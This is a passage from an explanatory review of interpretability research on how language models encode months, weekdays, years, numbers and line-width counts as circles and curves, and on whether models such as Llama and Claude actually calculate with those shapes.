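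$$1+2\,(0.5\times0.866+0.25\times0.5+0-0.0625\times0.5-0.03125\times0.866)-0.0156=1.98.$$

The wave's value in January is 1, so the factor is 1.98. The other months have the same factor, and so does the matching sine wave. Faster waves have smaller factors.

| Cycles per year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor | 1.98 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

The embeddings vary most along the waves with the largest factors. Their first two principal components are therefore the cosine and sine of one cycle per year, and the embedding of month $m$ begins

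$$0.58\cos(30°m),\quad 0.58\sin(30°m),\quad 0.41\cos(60°m),\quad 0.41\sin(60°m),\ \dots$$

The first two coordinates put the twelve months on a circle in calendar order. The next two put them on a smaller circle, which they go round twice. Any table with this symmetry has waves as its components. How fast the entries fall affects only the circles' sizes and order.

The symmetry holds approximately in real text. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, built the table from 17 million words of Wikipedia. They kept only the 16% of occurrences of "may" that looked like dates, because the word is usually a verb. When each entry was replaced with the average for its time gap, the averages accounted for 87% of the variation in the table. In the embeddings computed from the table, the typical step from one month to the next was 31° on the first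 circle and 66° on the second, compared with the 30° and 60° that the theory predicts. Perfect symmetry would also give each cosine the same factor as its sine, but the measured factors were 2.17 and 1.59 for the first circle, and 0.88 and 0.76 for the second.

### Ranges with ends

Years don't wrap around, so shifting them pushes some off the end of the range. Karkada and colleagues solved this case for entries that fall exponentially with the gap between two years. Let the range run from $x=-1$ to $x=1$, and let $\sigma$ be the distance over which an entry falls to 37% of its value. With an exponential decline, the problem reduces to the equation for a vibrating string, so the components are still sines and cosines. Their frequencies, however, have to satisfy conditions at the two ends. For the sines, $\sin(kx)$, the condition is

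$$\tan k=-\sigma k.$$

If $\sigma=1$, the first four components complete 0.65, 1.05, 1.56 and 2.02 cycles over the range. Each has its own frequency, whereas the months' waves come in pairs with the same frequency. The first component rises through most of the range, and the second is high in the middle and low at both ends. Plotted against each other, they form an open arch instead of a circle. Each later component adds a faster, smaller wave, so the full curve has ripples.

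Karkada and colleagues compared these predictions with embeddings built from 3.4 million Wikipedia articles and with the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Both showed the circle of months and the rippled arch of years. Most of the visible departures from the predictions have an identifiable cause. The Wikipedia curve has kinks at the two world wars, probably because so many articles discuss those years. Gemma's representations of years that share their last digits are unusually similar because it reads each digit as a separate token. May sits off Gemma's circle until the prompt makes clear that it is a month.

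The agreement is good, but Karkada and colleagues judged much of it by eye, and their predictions match the relative sizes of the waves better than the absolute sizes. They also proved their results only for word embeddings. A transformer learns from much more than pairs of words, so for Gemma the theory is a plausible explanation that fits the evidence but has not been proved.

### The circle survives without the months' own counts

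The months still form a circle when counts of months near other months are removed, so the circle doesn't come from those counts alone. Karkada and colleagues set every entry for a pair of months in their co-occurrence table to zero, as though no two months appeared together more often than chance. This imitates deleting every sentence that mentions two months, although they edited the table and did not retrain on edited text. They then computed embeddings with 1,000 coordinates for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months in the resulting circle were in the right order, and multiplying their embeddings together gave values close to the ones removed.

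The proposed explanation is that many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" appears more often near "August". Suppose that each of $N$ words is most common at a particular time of year, and that the entry for any two words depends only on how far apart those times are. The components of this larger table are again waves, and their factors grow in proportion to $N$ because each word adds a term to the sums. Removing the counts for pairs of months changes only 144 entries, however large $N$ is, so with enough seasonal words the main waves barely change.

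A smaller experiment supports this account. Ten seasonal words were enough to restore the circle with the months' own entries still at zero. The words "one" to "seventeen", which are not seasonal, did not put the months in order.

The limit of 1,000 coordinates matters too. In the simplest version of the theory, embeddings with enough coordinates to reproduce the whole table would also reproduce the zeros. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect in networks that compress and then reconstruct a list of which words occur in a passage. Under strong compression, the months formed a circle, and words such as "Christmas" lay near the months they appear with. With more coordinates, the months moved toward directions at right angles to one another, and the circle disappeared. Roman numerals kept their ordered arrangement for longer.

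### Where the periods of 2, 5 and 10 come from

The waves in number embeddings have a peak at period 10, so something in the text has to repeat every ten numbers. The explanation given for years doesn't explain this peak, because if numbers simply appeared together less often as the gap between them grew, slow waves would dominate and there would be no peak at period 10.

In music, a faster wave can be the strongest. Storan and colleagues counted which major and minor chords occur close together in 371 Bach chorales. Chords a fifth (seven semitones) apart are musically close but far apart in pitch. The strongest wave in the embeddings goes round five times per octave, which places chords a fifth apart next to each other on the circle of fifths from music theory.

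For numbers, Fu and colleagues found a simpler source of repetition in the text itself. They counted how often each number from 0 to 999 occurs in a large collection of text and took the Fourier transform of the counts. The result has spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, probably because people favour round numbers. Extra counts at every multiple of 10 produce a wave of period 10 and its overtones, which include periods 5 and 2. The invented neuron in the first section produced overtones of period 7 in the same way.

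Fu and colleagues found the same spikes in transformers, in recurrent designs such as Mamba, and in the older word embeddings GloVe and FastText. To test whether number frequencies alone can produce the spikes, they replaced every number in a transformer's training text with one drawn at random. This kept the overall frequencies but removed any connection between a number and its context. The transformer trained on this text had nearly the same spikes, but linear probes could no longer recover remainders from its embeddings.

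Models can come to resemble one another in two ways. In spectral convergence, their embeddings have the same spikes. In geometric convergence, a linear probe can also read the remainder from the embeddings. Spectral convergence is much more common.

### What the theorem on spikes proves

To see why the two can come apart, sort the numbers 0 to $N-1$ into $T$ groups by their remainder after division by $T$. Let $\mu_r$ be the average embedding of the group with remainder $r$, and $\mu$ the overall average. Fu and colleagues show that the total power $\Phi_T$ at period $T$ and its overtones satisfies

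$$\frac{\Phi_T}{N}=\frac1T\sum_{r=0}^{T-1}\lVert\mu_r-\mu\rVert^2.$$

This holds because a wave with one of these periods has the same value on every number in a group, so only the group averages affect its size. If $\Phi_T$ is zero, all the averages are equal. The best fit for logistic regression, the linear probe Fu and colleagues used, then ignores the embedding and does no better than chance. Power at period $T$ is therefore necessary for this probe to read the remainder.

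The condition is less strict for linear boundaries in general. Suppose the embedding of $n$ is the single number $\sin(90°n)$, which repeats 0, 1, 0, −1. Even and odd numbers both have an average embedding of 0, so the embedding has no power at period 2. Yet if we call a number odd whenever its embedding exceeds 0.5, we are right 75% of the time.

To show that power is not sufficient, Fu and colleagues use the general form of the first section's example, in which $n=r+Tm$ has the embedding

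$$e(n)=Ar+Bm.$$

As before, a large $B$ interleaves the groups without changing $\Phi_T$. The proof also limits a probe's accuracy in this case. For $T=10$, $A=5$, $B=50$ and the numbers 0 to 999, the formula becomes $e(n)=5n$, so the numbers lie along the line in their usual order and their remainders repeatedly run from 0 to 9. A linear probe can divide this line into at most ten intervals, each with one predicted remainder. Every complete run of ten numbers within an interval contains only one correct answer, and the nine cuts can add at most nine more. The probe therefore gets at most 109 of the 1,000 numbers right, compared with 100 by chance.

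The example is limited evidence about visible spikes, because the embedding $5n$ is a straight line whose power falls smoothly with frequency, with no peak at period 10. The theorem concerns the amount of power at a period, while researchers usually look for a peak above the neighbouring frequencies.

A real peak can still be useless to a probe. Suppose the embedding is $\cos(36°n)$ plus a random error with a standard deviation of 5. Over 1,000 numbers, the power at period 10 is about eleven times the power at nearby frequencies, because the Fourier transform combines all the numbers and the errors largely cancel. A probe has to classify each number separately, so it would be right only about 12% of the time.

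### The same spikes with different probe scores

Fu and colleagues trained networks of several designs, most with around 300 million weights, on the same 10 billion tokens of text and compared them. Gated DeltaNet in the table is a modern recurrent network. On their scale from 0 (chance) to 100, a score of 85 at period 10 means about 87% of answers are correct.

| Source of the embeddings | Score, period 2 | Score, period 10 |
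|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM | chance | chance |
| LSTM with residual connections | 85 | 39 |
| Raw number frequencies | chance | chance |

The ordinary LSTM fails despite its larger spike because it separates the ten groups poorly. Even in the direction that separates them best, the ratio of variation between groups to variation within them is about a hundred times smaller than in the transformer. The LSTM's spectrum also closely resembles that of the raw number frequencies, so its embeddings may record little about a number beyond how common it is.

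Reducing the LSTM from 12 layers to 4 made no difference, but residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, helped a lot. The LSTM's failure is therefore not a general limitation of recurrent networks, as Gated DeltaNet's scores also show.

### Which parts of training matter

The optimizer, the rule for updating weights during training, had a smaller and less consistent effect. The transformer scored 85 at period 10 with the Muon optimizer and 72 with the more common AdamW. Mamba-2, another recurrent network, scored slightly higher with AdamW (80) than with Muon (77).

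Changes to the text had larger effects. Fu and colleagues trained the same transformer under several restricted conditions, and the spikes remained in all of them.

| Training condition | Score, period 10 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 85 |
| At most 8 numbers can interact | 77 |
| Context limited to 64 tokens | 72 |
| No two numbers can interact | 45 |
| Context limited to 2 tokens | 41 |
| Number sequences moved into unrelated text | 29 |
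| Each number drawn at random | chance |

The words around a number are clearly informative, since moving number sequences into unrelated text lowers the score by 56 points. Interactions between numbers also provide information. A network without them still scores 45, and allowing up to eight numbers to interact closes most of the gap to the ordinary score. Word2vec, trained on the same text, scored 29.

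The tokenizer matters when a network learns only addition. Fu and colleagues trained transformers to add numbers of up to nine digits, split into tokens of three digits each. The last token of the sum is then the sum of the two last tokens modulo 1,000, so the network has to learn modular addition, and probes for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 were almost perfect. When the numbers were below 1,000 and their sums also fit in one token, the network did not need modular addition. The waves then varied with the optimizer and the random starting weights, and the probes stayed near chance. On six-digit addition, three-digit tokens produced the waves but a tokenizer that kept most numbers whole did not, which suggests that the tokenizer itself makes the difference.

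The number base determines which periods appear. Networks trained on addition in base 10 learned remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10, and those trained in base 15 learned remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15. Probes detected no learned remainders in base 16. Fu and colleagues suggest the Chinese Remainder Theorem as an explanation, because 10 and 15 are products of two numbers that share no factors and 16 is not. This is a reasonable guess, but it rests on only three bases. It is still surprising that the base-16 network did not learn whether a sum is even, since the last digit alone determines this.

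Base 10 doesn't explain all the periodic patterns in larger models. Although 3 is not a factor of 10, probes for remainders modulo 3 scored 34 in Llama 3.2 1B, 74 in the 3B version and nearly 100 in Llama 3 8B. These experiments don't show why.

### Reading a spectrum

A clear spike at period 10 is good evidence that the average embeddings of numbers with different last digits differ. It makes a search for circles worthwhile, and without it there is reason to doubt that a linear probe will find much. The spike does not show whether the last digit of any particular number is readable. It also doesn't show whether the network learned anything about how numbers relate to one another, since random numbers with the right frequencies produce the same spikes.

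Prieto and colleagues suggest narrowing down where a shape came from by checking whether it matches how the inputs occur together. They trained a small network on modular addition, giving it each pair of numbers only once, so there were no correlations between numbers to copy. The network still developed circles. Accuracy stayed at 94% when they kept only the directions containing the relevant waves, and fell to 3% when they removed those directions. In this case, the circles must have developed because they help with the calculation.

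For months and ordinary numbers, the circle matches patterns in the text. Those patterns are enough to explain why a language model has the circle, but the model may still use it to calculate. Testing this requires changing the circle and checking whether the model's answers change.

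## Do language models calculate with the circles found inside them?

A model that represents the twelve months as points on a circle could work out "six months after August" by rotating August's point halfway around the circle to February. This would be the Clock algorithm from small modular addition networks, with a modulus of 12. But the circle could instead be a by-product of seasonal words in the training text, and the model could do the calculation elsewhere. Experiments suggest that language models use the circle to represent the month or day a question starts from, but that the best-studied model then adds in base 10.

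### When a circle counts as one feature

Two unrelated features can look like one when we plot them against each other, so Engels and colleagues first defined when a feature needs more than one dimension. A feature is reducible if we can rotate and shift its coordinates so that it splits into either statistically independent parts, such as the latitude and longitude of a place, or a mixture, in which some inputs use fewer dimensions than the rest. Breeds of dog would be a mixture if each breed had its own direction, since only one breed is active at a time.

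Days and months on a circle can't be split into independent parts. If two coordinates are independent, every value of one occurs with every value of the other, so the points form a grid. A straight line crosses a circle at most twice, so a grid on a circle has at most two rows and two columns, which gives four points, too few for seven days or twelve months. Four equally common seasons, a quarter turn apart, would form such a grid and would split into two yes-or-no features, "spring or summer" and "summer or autumn".

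The mixture condition is less clear-cut. A line through two of the seven days contains two sevenths of the points, so the days count as a mixture under the strict definition, although an unbroken ring of points would not. Engels and colleagues therefore score features by degree on both conditions, and they note that a circle with points between the days would score better.

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to search for features like these circles. Training penalizes an autoencoder for using two dictionary items at once, so it tends to cover a circle with many items that point in similar directions. The researchers grouped similar items, rebuilt GPT-2's activations from one group at a time and scored the results. They had already picked out by eye the groups for days of the week, months and years of the 20th century, which ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000. Days and months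 also formed circles in Mistral 7B. They could interpret few other groups, and they don't know whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

### Replacing one day with another

Finding the circles supports only the weakest of the four claims in the first section, that the pattern is present. To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues wrote 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and 144 such as "Four months from January is".

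| Model | Correct on days, out of 49 | Correct on months, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Random guessing would get about 7 and 12 right, so GPT-2 has the circles but can't do these calculations at all.

In the other two models, Engels and colleagues changed the activations at the token for the starting day or month. They trained a probe to find a circle within the first five principal components, then replaced the starting day's position on that circle with another day's. For "Two days from Monday", substituting Thursday's position should change the answer to Saturday. They calculated the new position from the formula for a circle, without using any activations recorded for Thursday, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the questions.

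In the early layers, this had almost the same effect on the logits as replacing all of the token's activations with those for the new day, and it usually worked better than copying the five principal components. They also tried positions inside and outside the circle in layer 5 of Mistral, and the results suggest that the model uses the angle to determine the starting day. The plane the autoencoder had found in layer 8 worked nearly as well as the probe's and was more robust. When they applied both planes to layer 6, the autoencoder's still had a strong effect, while the probe's had almost none.

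This is good evidence for the third claim, that the network uses the pattern, but only where the circle represents the starting day or month. Setting the other activations to their average removes competing information, so the experiment shows that the circle is enough to supply the starting day or month, though the model may normally use other information too. The experiment also doesn't show how the model adds. To add six months to August, a model could rotate August's point by half a turn, or it could convert August to the number 8 and add 6. Either way, its answer would change if we replaced August with May.

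### From August to 14 to February

*Arithmetic in the Wild* traces how Llama-3.1-8B adds. The researchers asked the model about months, weekdays and 24-hour times, with offsets of up to two full cycles, and also gave it ordinary sums such as "6+8=". They numbered the months from January = 1, so "six months after August" corresponds to 6 + 8 = 14, and subtracting 12 gives 2, which is February.

Rotation and base-10 addition would lead to different mistakes. On a circle, "four months after January" and "four months after November" need the same rotation, so they should be equally easy, but Llama's accuracy depends heavily on the size of the sum.

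| Size of the sum | Months | Weekdays | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one cycle | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| In the second cycle | 68% | 88% | 81% |
| In the third cycle | 31% | 25% | 18% |

This pattern suggests that the model treats the months as having a beginning and an end, but it doesn't show which algorithm the model uses. Larger sums also involve larger offsets, which could be harder for other reasons.

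To locate the calculation, the researchers looked for sets of 8 to 16 directions in the residual stream, with each set carrying a single piece of information, such as the starting month. They trained each set so that copying activity along its directions from one question to another changed the answer as intended. For example, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should give December, which is two months after October.

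Swapping the starting point or the offset at the question's last token, just before the neurons of layer 18 of 32, gave the intended answer 93% to 99% of the time on new pairs of questions about months, weekdays and hours. Just after those neurons, swapping the starting month worked about 80 percentage points less often, but the answer itself could now be swapped. Ordinary addition showed a similar change at the same layer, although its two inputs were harder to separate.

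Llama also has circles for days and months, which the researchers found in many layers at the token for the starting day or month. At the last token, where the model combines the two inputs, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, although the model already has the answer in some form several layers earlier. They searched only the first five principal components, so they could have missed a faint circle at layer 18, but the next experiments make that unlikely to matter.

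### Swapping sums and months

If the model computes 14 on the way to February, activity from an ordinary sum should also lead it to February when copied into a question about months. The researchers copied layer-18 activity from prompts such as "6+8=" into unrelated questions, along the directions they had trained for the two tasks. The model then answered February about as often as it normally gets such questions right. The same method also worked at least 40% of the time for weekdays and hours.

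Copying in the other direction, from a month question into an addition prompt, reveals the intermediate sum. Activity from "six months after August" made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114. The model gave the expected number, with or without extra hundreds, in over 60% of cases, and the swap never made a month a more likely answer. When two questions had the same month as their answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, the model produced different numbers. A circle of months can't distinguish these sums, because 3 and 15 are the same point on it.

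The swaps also show that when Llama got a question about months wrong, it had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum to a month. For example, it gets "twenty months after October" wrong, where the correct sum is 30. Across the month questions it got wrong, the copied activity still produced the correct sum 63% of the time.

This evidence is stronger than the original search for directions, because nobody trained these directions to convert between sums and months. Directions trained to change an answer can do so through a route that the model doesn't normally use, as in the experiment by Makelov and colleagues described in the first section.

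### The waves and the neurons that add them

The intermediate sum uses the same waves as ordinary addition. The researchers trained probes only on sums and recovered waves with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. When they applied the probes to the questions about months, days and hours, the activations again formed circles with base-10 periods. The calculation for August is as follows.

| Period of the circle | August, 8 | Six | Total | Position of February, 2 |
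|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 240° | 180° | 60° | 60° |
| 10 | 288° | 216° | 144° | 72° |
| 5 | 216° | 72° | 288° | 144° |
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° |

Adding the angles on a circle of period 12 would give February directly. On the circles of period 5 and 10, the sum is 14, which is at a different point from 2, so the model needs a further step to get from 14 to February. Periods 2, 5 and 10 together can't distinguish 14 from 4, which would be April, so the model also needs waves with longer periods, such as 20 and 50.

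The researchers tested whether the waves affect the answer by setting them to the values for a different sum. For "four months after March", where the sum is 7, setting the waves to the values for 6 should produce June instead of July. This worked well on average in all four tasks, but only when they made the waves ten times their usual size. Results for single questions were much noisier. The method worked for most target months with "seven months after January" but largely failed with "three months after January".

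Such a large boost pushes activations far outside their normal range, so the experiment is weak evidence about how much the model relies on these waves alone. Later layers may also use information that the probes missed. The swaps between tasks don't have the first problem, because they used activity at its natural size.

A small group of neurons in layer 18 does most of the addition. The researchers selected 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, whose output weights lie mostly along the directions for the answer to a sum. All but one of the neurons that met the same criterion for months, weekdays or hours were among these 28. The next table gives the model's accuracy for offsets of up to one cycle, with either these neurons or all the others in the layer switched off.

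| Task | No change | 28 neurons off | All others off | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |

The neurons fall into groups by period. A neuron whose firing repeats every 5 steps as the sum increases also writes to the circle of period 5, and its group's outputs add up to an arrow that points roughly to the sum's position on that circle. Two neurons handle whether the sum is even or odd. Switching off only these two neurons shifts probability from the correct answer to its neighbours, for example from February to January and March.

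Each neuron in Llama computes two weighted sums, passes one through a simple function, and multiplies the result by the other. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, one sum depends mainly on the starting point and the other on the offset. For example, one neuron's first sum is high when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and its second is high when the offset is one more than a multiple of 5. The angle-addition identities need products of this kind, which makes something like the Clock algorithm plausible on the base-10 circles. However, the researchers did not fit the identities to these neurons, so we can't say how closely the neurons follow that algorithm.

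The explanation fits weekdays less neatly, which have no agreed first day. When the researchers copied activity from weekday questions into sums, the results fitted a numbering with Monday as 5. When they changed the waves directly, the best numbering had Monday as 2, counting from Saturday as 0. They say they don't understand how the model numbers the days, although switching off the shared neurons clearly harms its answers.

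*Arithmetic in the Wild* therefore supports the third claim for the base-10 waves. It also supports much of the fourth claim (a stated algorithm) for the addition step. How the model converts 14 to February remains unexplained. The circle for the answer could be part of that conversion or only how the model stores the result. The study also covers only one model and only questions that count forward.

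### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

A formula for a circle gives a position for every angle, including those between the days. If the seven days are evenly spaced, the point halfway between Monday and Tuesday is about 26° from each. That point could mean midnight or uncertainty about which day it is, or it could mean nothing.

Engels and colleagues found a hint that positions between the days on the weekday circle represent time of day. They gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and plotted the activations in layer 30. Early times lay slightly toward the previous day and late times toward the next. The plot does not show whether the model uses these shifts.

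*Spokes, Not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) measured how far the hour shifts the weekdays on their circle and tested whether those shifts matter. Llama-3.1-8B was given sentences that named an hour and a day. The strongest direction of variation followed the hour, and the weekdays formed a circle in a plane nearly at right angles to it. The hour shifted the days around the circle in the expected direction, but by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. If the circle worked like a clock that goes round once a week, times near midnight should shift a day almost halfway to the next, or 22° to 30°. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of about the same size as the hour did.

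They then asked the model to complete phrases such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving Wednesday's representation halfway along the circle toward Tuesday or Thursday changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours (about a minute). A change of the same size along the separate direction for early and late moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. Llama clearly represents the time of day, but it doesn't seem to use the angle on the weekday circle to do so.

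Wording that leaves the day uncertain doesn't place activations in the gaps between days on the circle either. Gupta and colleagues used sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" and varied how strongly the wording favoured one of two days. As the wording became more balanced, the activations moved toward the centre of the circle, along the line from the centre to one of the two days. When the days were two apart, for example, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the circle's radius, with almost no change in angle. The results are clearest for days two or three apart. For neighbouring days, the two groups of activations were too close together to separate cleanly, so some doubt remains about the gaps between them.

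In ordinary text, the earlier words mostly move the whole circle and seldom move a day around it, but the shifts make the gaps between days look full. Gupta and colleagues took 32,799 excerpts of web text that ended in a weekday and projected the activations for that last word onto the plane of the circle. Activations for the same day were spread out by 0.65 of the circle's radius, not much less than the 0.90 between neighbouring days. When the researchers replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days, all seven points tended to shift together, keeping their arrangement. After they subtracted this common shift, the spread fell to 0.23 and the activations formed seven separate clusters.

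### Smooth changes late, steps early

Another way to study the gaps is to move an activation through them and watch the output. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues did this in Llama-3.1-8B in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), using questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" They averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. Researchers call a smooth curve or surface a manifold. They fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities, which also formed a loop because the model gave most of the remaining probability to neighbouring days.

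Distances along the two curves matched closely, with a correlation of 0.99 for days and 0.89 for months. Straight-line distances between activations had lower correlations with the output curve, at 0.89 for days and 0.53 for months.

Wurgaft and colleagues then moved the activation from one answer to another in 50 steps. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday in order, whereas along a straight line, probability tended to jump between days that aren't neighbours. If the days are evenly spaced on a circle, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 22% of the way from the centre to the rim, far from every day. The outputs along the curve also stayed closer to those the model normally produces. For days, the total deviation was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along straight lines.

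The comparison isn't quite even. The intervention along the curve changed only the 64 directions in which the activations vary most and kept the rest of each question's activations, while the one along the straight line replaced them entirely. This mismatch could account for some of the difference.

In a shorter account of the work, Wurgaft, Rager and Kowal note that a path through activation space could have produced messy, unrelated changes in the output. This is true in general, but less so at the last token in layer 28, where they made the change. They chose that point so that the representation of the answer would be complete, and only three layers remain after it. A circle so close to the output can produce smooth changes with almost no further calculation. For example, if each day's logit is 10 times the cosine of its angle from the current point, then as the point moves from Thursday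 to Friday, Thursday's probability is about 87% a quarter of the way along, 50% halfway and 13% at three quarters.

Gupta and colleagues instead changed the representation in layer 2, at the weekday's token, in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They moved it around the same kind of curve in equal steps and measured the effect on the output and on layer 28. Each step had a small effect near any of the seven days and a large effect between them, so the output changed in jumps.

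They also measured how strongly layer 28 responds to a tiny change at points in and around the circle. Sensitivity was lowest at the seven days, and the low-sensitivity regions stretched inward and outward like spokes. Earlier work had found that a network's natural activations often lie in regions of low sensitivity, which suggests the points between the days are unnatural for the model.

The size of this effect depends on which directions are measured. For changes along the circle, layer 28 was 3.7 times as sensitive at points between the days as at the days themselves in Llama, 6.7 times in Mistral 7B and 1.3 times in GPT-2 XL. Averaged over all directions, the ratios were only 1.12, 1.30 and 1.01. Part of the effect comes from the logits for the weekday names, but the seven-part pattern remained when Gupta and colleagues excluded those names. They caution that it is still unclear whether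 low sensitivity reliably identifies natural activations.

The choice of layer can reconcile the two studies. When Gupta and colleagues repeated their test on the questions that Wurgaft and colleagues had used, they found both results in the same model. They saw steps when they changed the weekday's token in layer 2 and smooth changes when they changed the last token in layer 28. The steps also became sharper as more layers followed the change. The layers between 2 and 28 seem to push a point that lies between two days toward the nearer day, while the few layers after 28 can do little of this.

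The two positions also hold different information. In layer 2, the last token contains nothing useful about the answer. A simple readout of the answer from that token exceeds 80% accuracy only from layer 18 on, which is where *Arithmetic in the Wild* locates the addition. Gupta and colleagues therefore moved the day in the prompt, while Wurgaft and colleagues moved the day the model was about to output. The steps would make sense if the model first identifies one of seven days and then looks up its number, but this wouldn't explain why they also appear in sentences without arithmetic.

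Wurgaft and colleagues support the third claim for the answer's circle, because changing the position on it changes the output in a predictable order, but they offer no algorithm to support the fourth. Gupta and colleagues confirm the first claim, that the days lie on a circle, and show that changing the day's position affects later layers. However, their results count against treating the angle as a continuous quantity. Some of the two groups' evidence agrees. In a larger Llama model, Wurgaft and colleagues found separate circles for different ranges of offsets, with less certain answers on the circles for larger offsets. There too, uncertainty varies across the circles rather than around them.

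These results also complicate the halfway test from the first section, which asked whether Thursday and Friday become equally likely when we move a point midway between them. A network's output changes continuously with its activations, so the two days must be equally likely at some point between them even if the network distinguishes only seven separate days. How the probabilities change along the whole path is more informative than their values at one point, and this has to be tested at a layer before the calculation. For weekdays in Llama, the change is closer to what we would expect from a table with seven entries than from a continuous scale. But weekdays are a natural candidate for separate entries because there are only seven, and Gupta and colleagues haven't yet run the same tests on a concept that varies continuously, such as colour.

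## Which other geometric shapes describe features?

Circles suit quantities that repeat. Language models can represent a quantity that only grows as an open curve, and the probabilities of several possibilities as a point in a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent.

### Counting characters on a curve

Much of the text that language models learn from, such as source code and old emails, has lines of limited width. To predict where a line ends, a model has to know how many characters the line already contains, but its input tokens don't include their lengths. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the line breaks correctly with high probability at every width.

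When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages followed a curve that twists through six dimensions, which hold 95% of the variance. A linear probe could still predict the count from the residual stream after layer 1 with an $R^2$ of 0.985, because the count rises steadily along one direction. The probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show that the counts lie along a straight line.

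The bends make nearby counts easier to distinguish. Placing 150 evenly spaced counts on a straight line requires a very large range of activation sizes, but transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer, which removes most differences in size. Giving each count its own direction would solve this problem but use 150 dimensions. A curve that keeps turning needs far fewer dimensions, and all its points can be about the same distance from the origin.

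Suppose we place the counts on a circle of radius 1, at 2° per character. Neighbouring counts are then 0.035 apart. If we instead use three circles of equal size, at 2°, 6° and 10° per character, and shrink them so that each point is still at distance 1 from the origin, neighbours are 0.119 apart. The similarity of two counts that differ by $d$ is

$$\tfrac13\big(\cos 2d+\cos 6d+\cos 10d\big),$$

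with the angles in degrees. It is 0.83 for counts 5 apart, 0.42 for counts 10 apart, −0.22 at 20 and 0.17 at 36. Gurnee and colleagues found the same pattern in Claude, where similarity falls below zero and then partly recovers. The ripples in the curve of years, described in an earlier section, have a similar origin.

The count is only approximate, since probes trained to identify it had a typical error of 5 characters. To test whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues removed its main directions from an early layer. This greatly increased the model's loss when the next token was a line break and had little effect otherwise. They also used a text wrapped at 50 characters whose last line stops after 42, just before "aluminum." The word doesn't fit, because it takes up ten characters with its space and full stop and only eight remain. Replacing the average activation for 42 with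 that for another count changed whether the model broke the line, even when they replaced it only in the six dimensions.

### Measuring the space left on a line

At the token that ends each earlier line, the model represents that line's width on a second curve. A few attention heads compare the two curves to find how much space is left. Each head applies one set of weights to the current token and another to each earlier token, then attends most where the dot product of the results is largest. The weights align the direction for each count with the direction for a slightly larger width, raising their cosine similarity from at most about 0.25 to nearly 1. The head therefore attends to the end of an earlier line when the current line is nearly full, whatever the width.

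On the circle with 2° per character, let $n$ be the count and $k$ the width. If the head rotates the count forward by $\epsilon$ characters, the dot product is

$$\cos\big(2^\circ\,(k-n-\epsilon)\big).$$

It depends only on the space left, $k-n$, and peaks when this space equals $\epsilon$. A straight line wouldn't allow this, because the head could only multiply $n$ by $k$, and the product keeps growing with both.

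One head's output cannot distinguish all the distances, however. With $\epsilon=11$, the formula gives the same value for 5 and 17 remaining characters, because they are equally far from the peak. Gurnee and colleagues found a head in Claude that has nearly the same output for those two distances. The model adds the outputs of several heads with different offsets, and the sum separates all the distances that matter.

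Later in the model, the space left on the line and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, a boundary computed from average activations scored 0.91 at predicting line breaks, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the error comes from wrong predictions of the next word, and this explanation doesn't yet cover words made of several tokens.

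Gurnee and colleagues also used their account to make the model miscount. In records of changes to code, the counting heads attend to the string "@@" instead of the previous line break. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum text without changing the line's length disrupted the model's prediction of the line break. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had a moderate effect. The more disruptive ones mostly looked like code and tended to draw the heads' attention away from the previous line break, as the account predicts.

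### Beliefs as points in a triangle

A model often has to predict text whose cause it can't observe. Suppose a process has three hidden states, A, B and C. At each step it has a 90% chance of staying in the same state and a 5% chance of moving to each of the others. The resulting state then emits its own letter 85% of the time and each of the other two letters 7.5% of the time. An observer who knows these rules but sees only the letters can calculate the probability of each state. Researchers call these three probabilities a belief state.

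If $b_i$ is the current probability of state $i$, $t_{ij}$ the probability of moving from $i$ to $j$, and $e_j(x)$ the probability that state $j$ emits the letter $x$, then after seeing $x$ the new probabilities are

$$b'_j=\frac{e_j(x)\sum_i b_i t_{ij}}{\sum_m e_m(x)\sum_i b_i t_{im}}.$$

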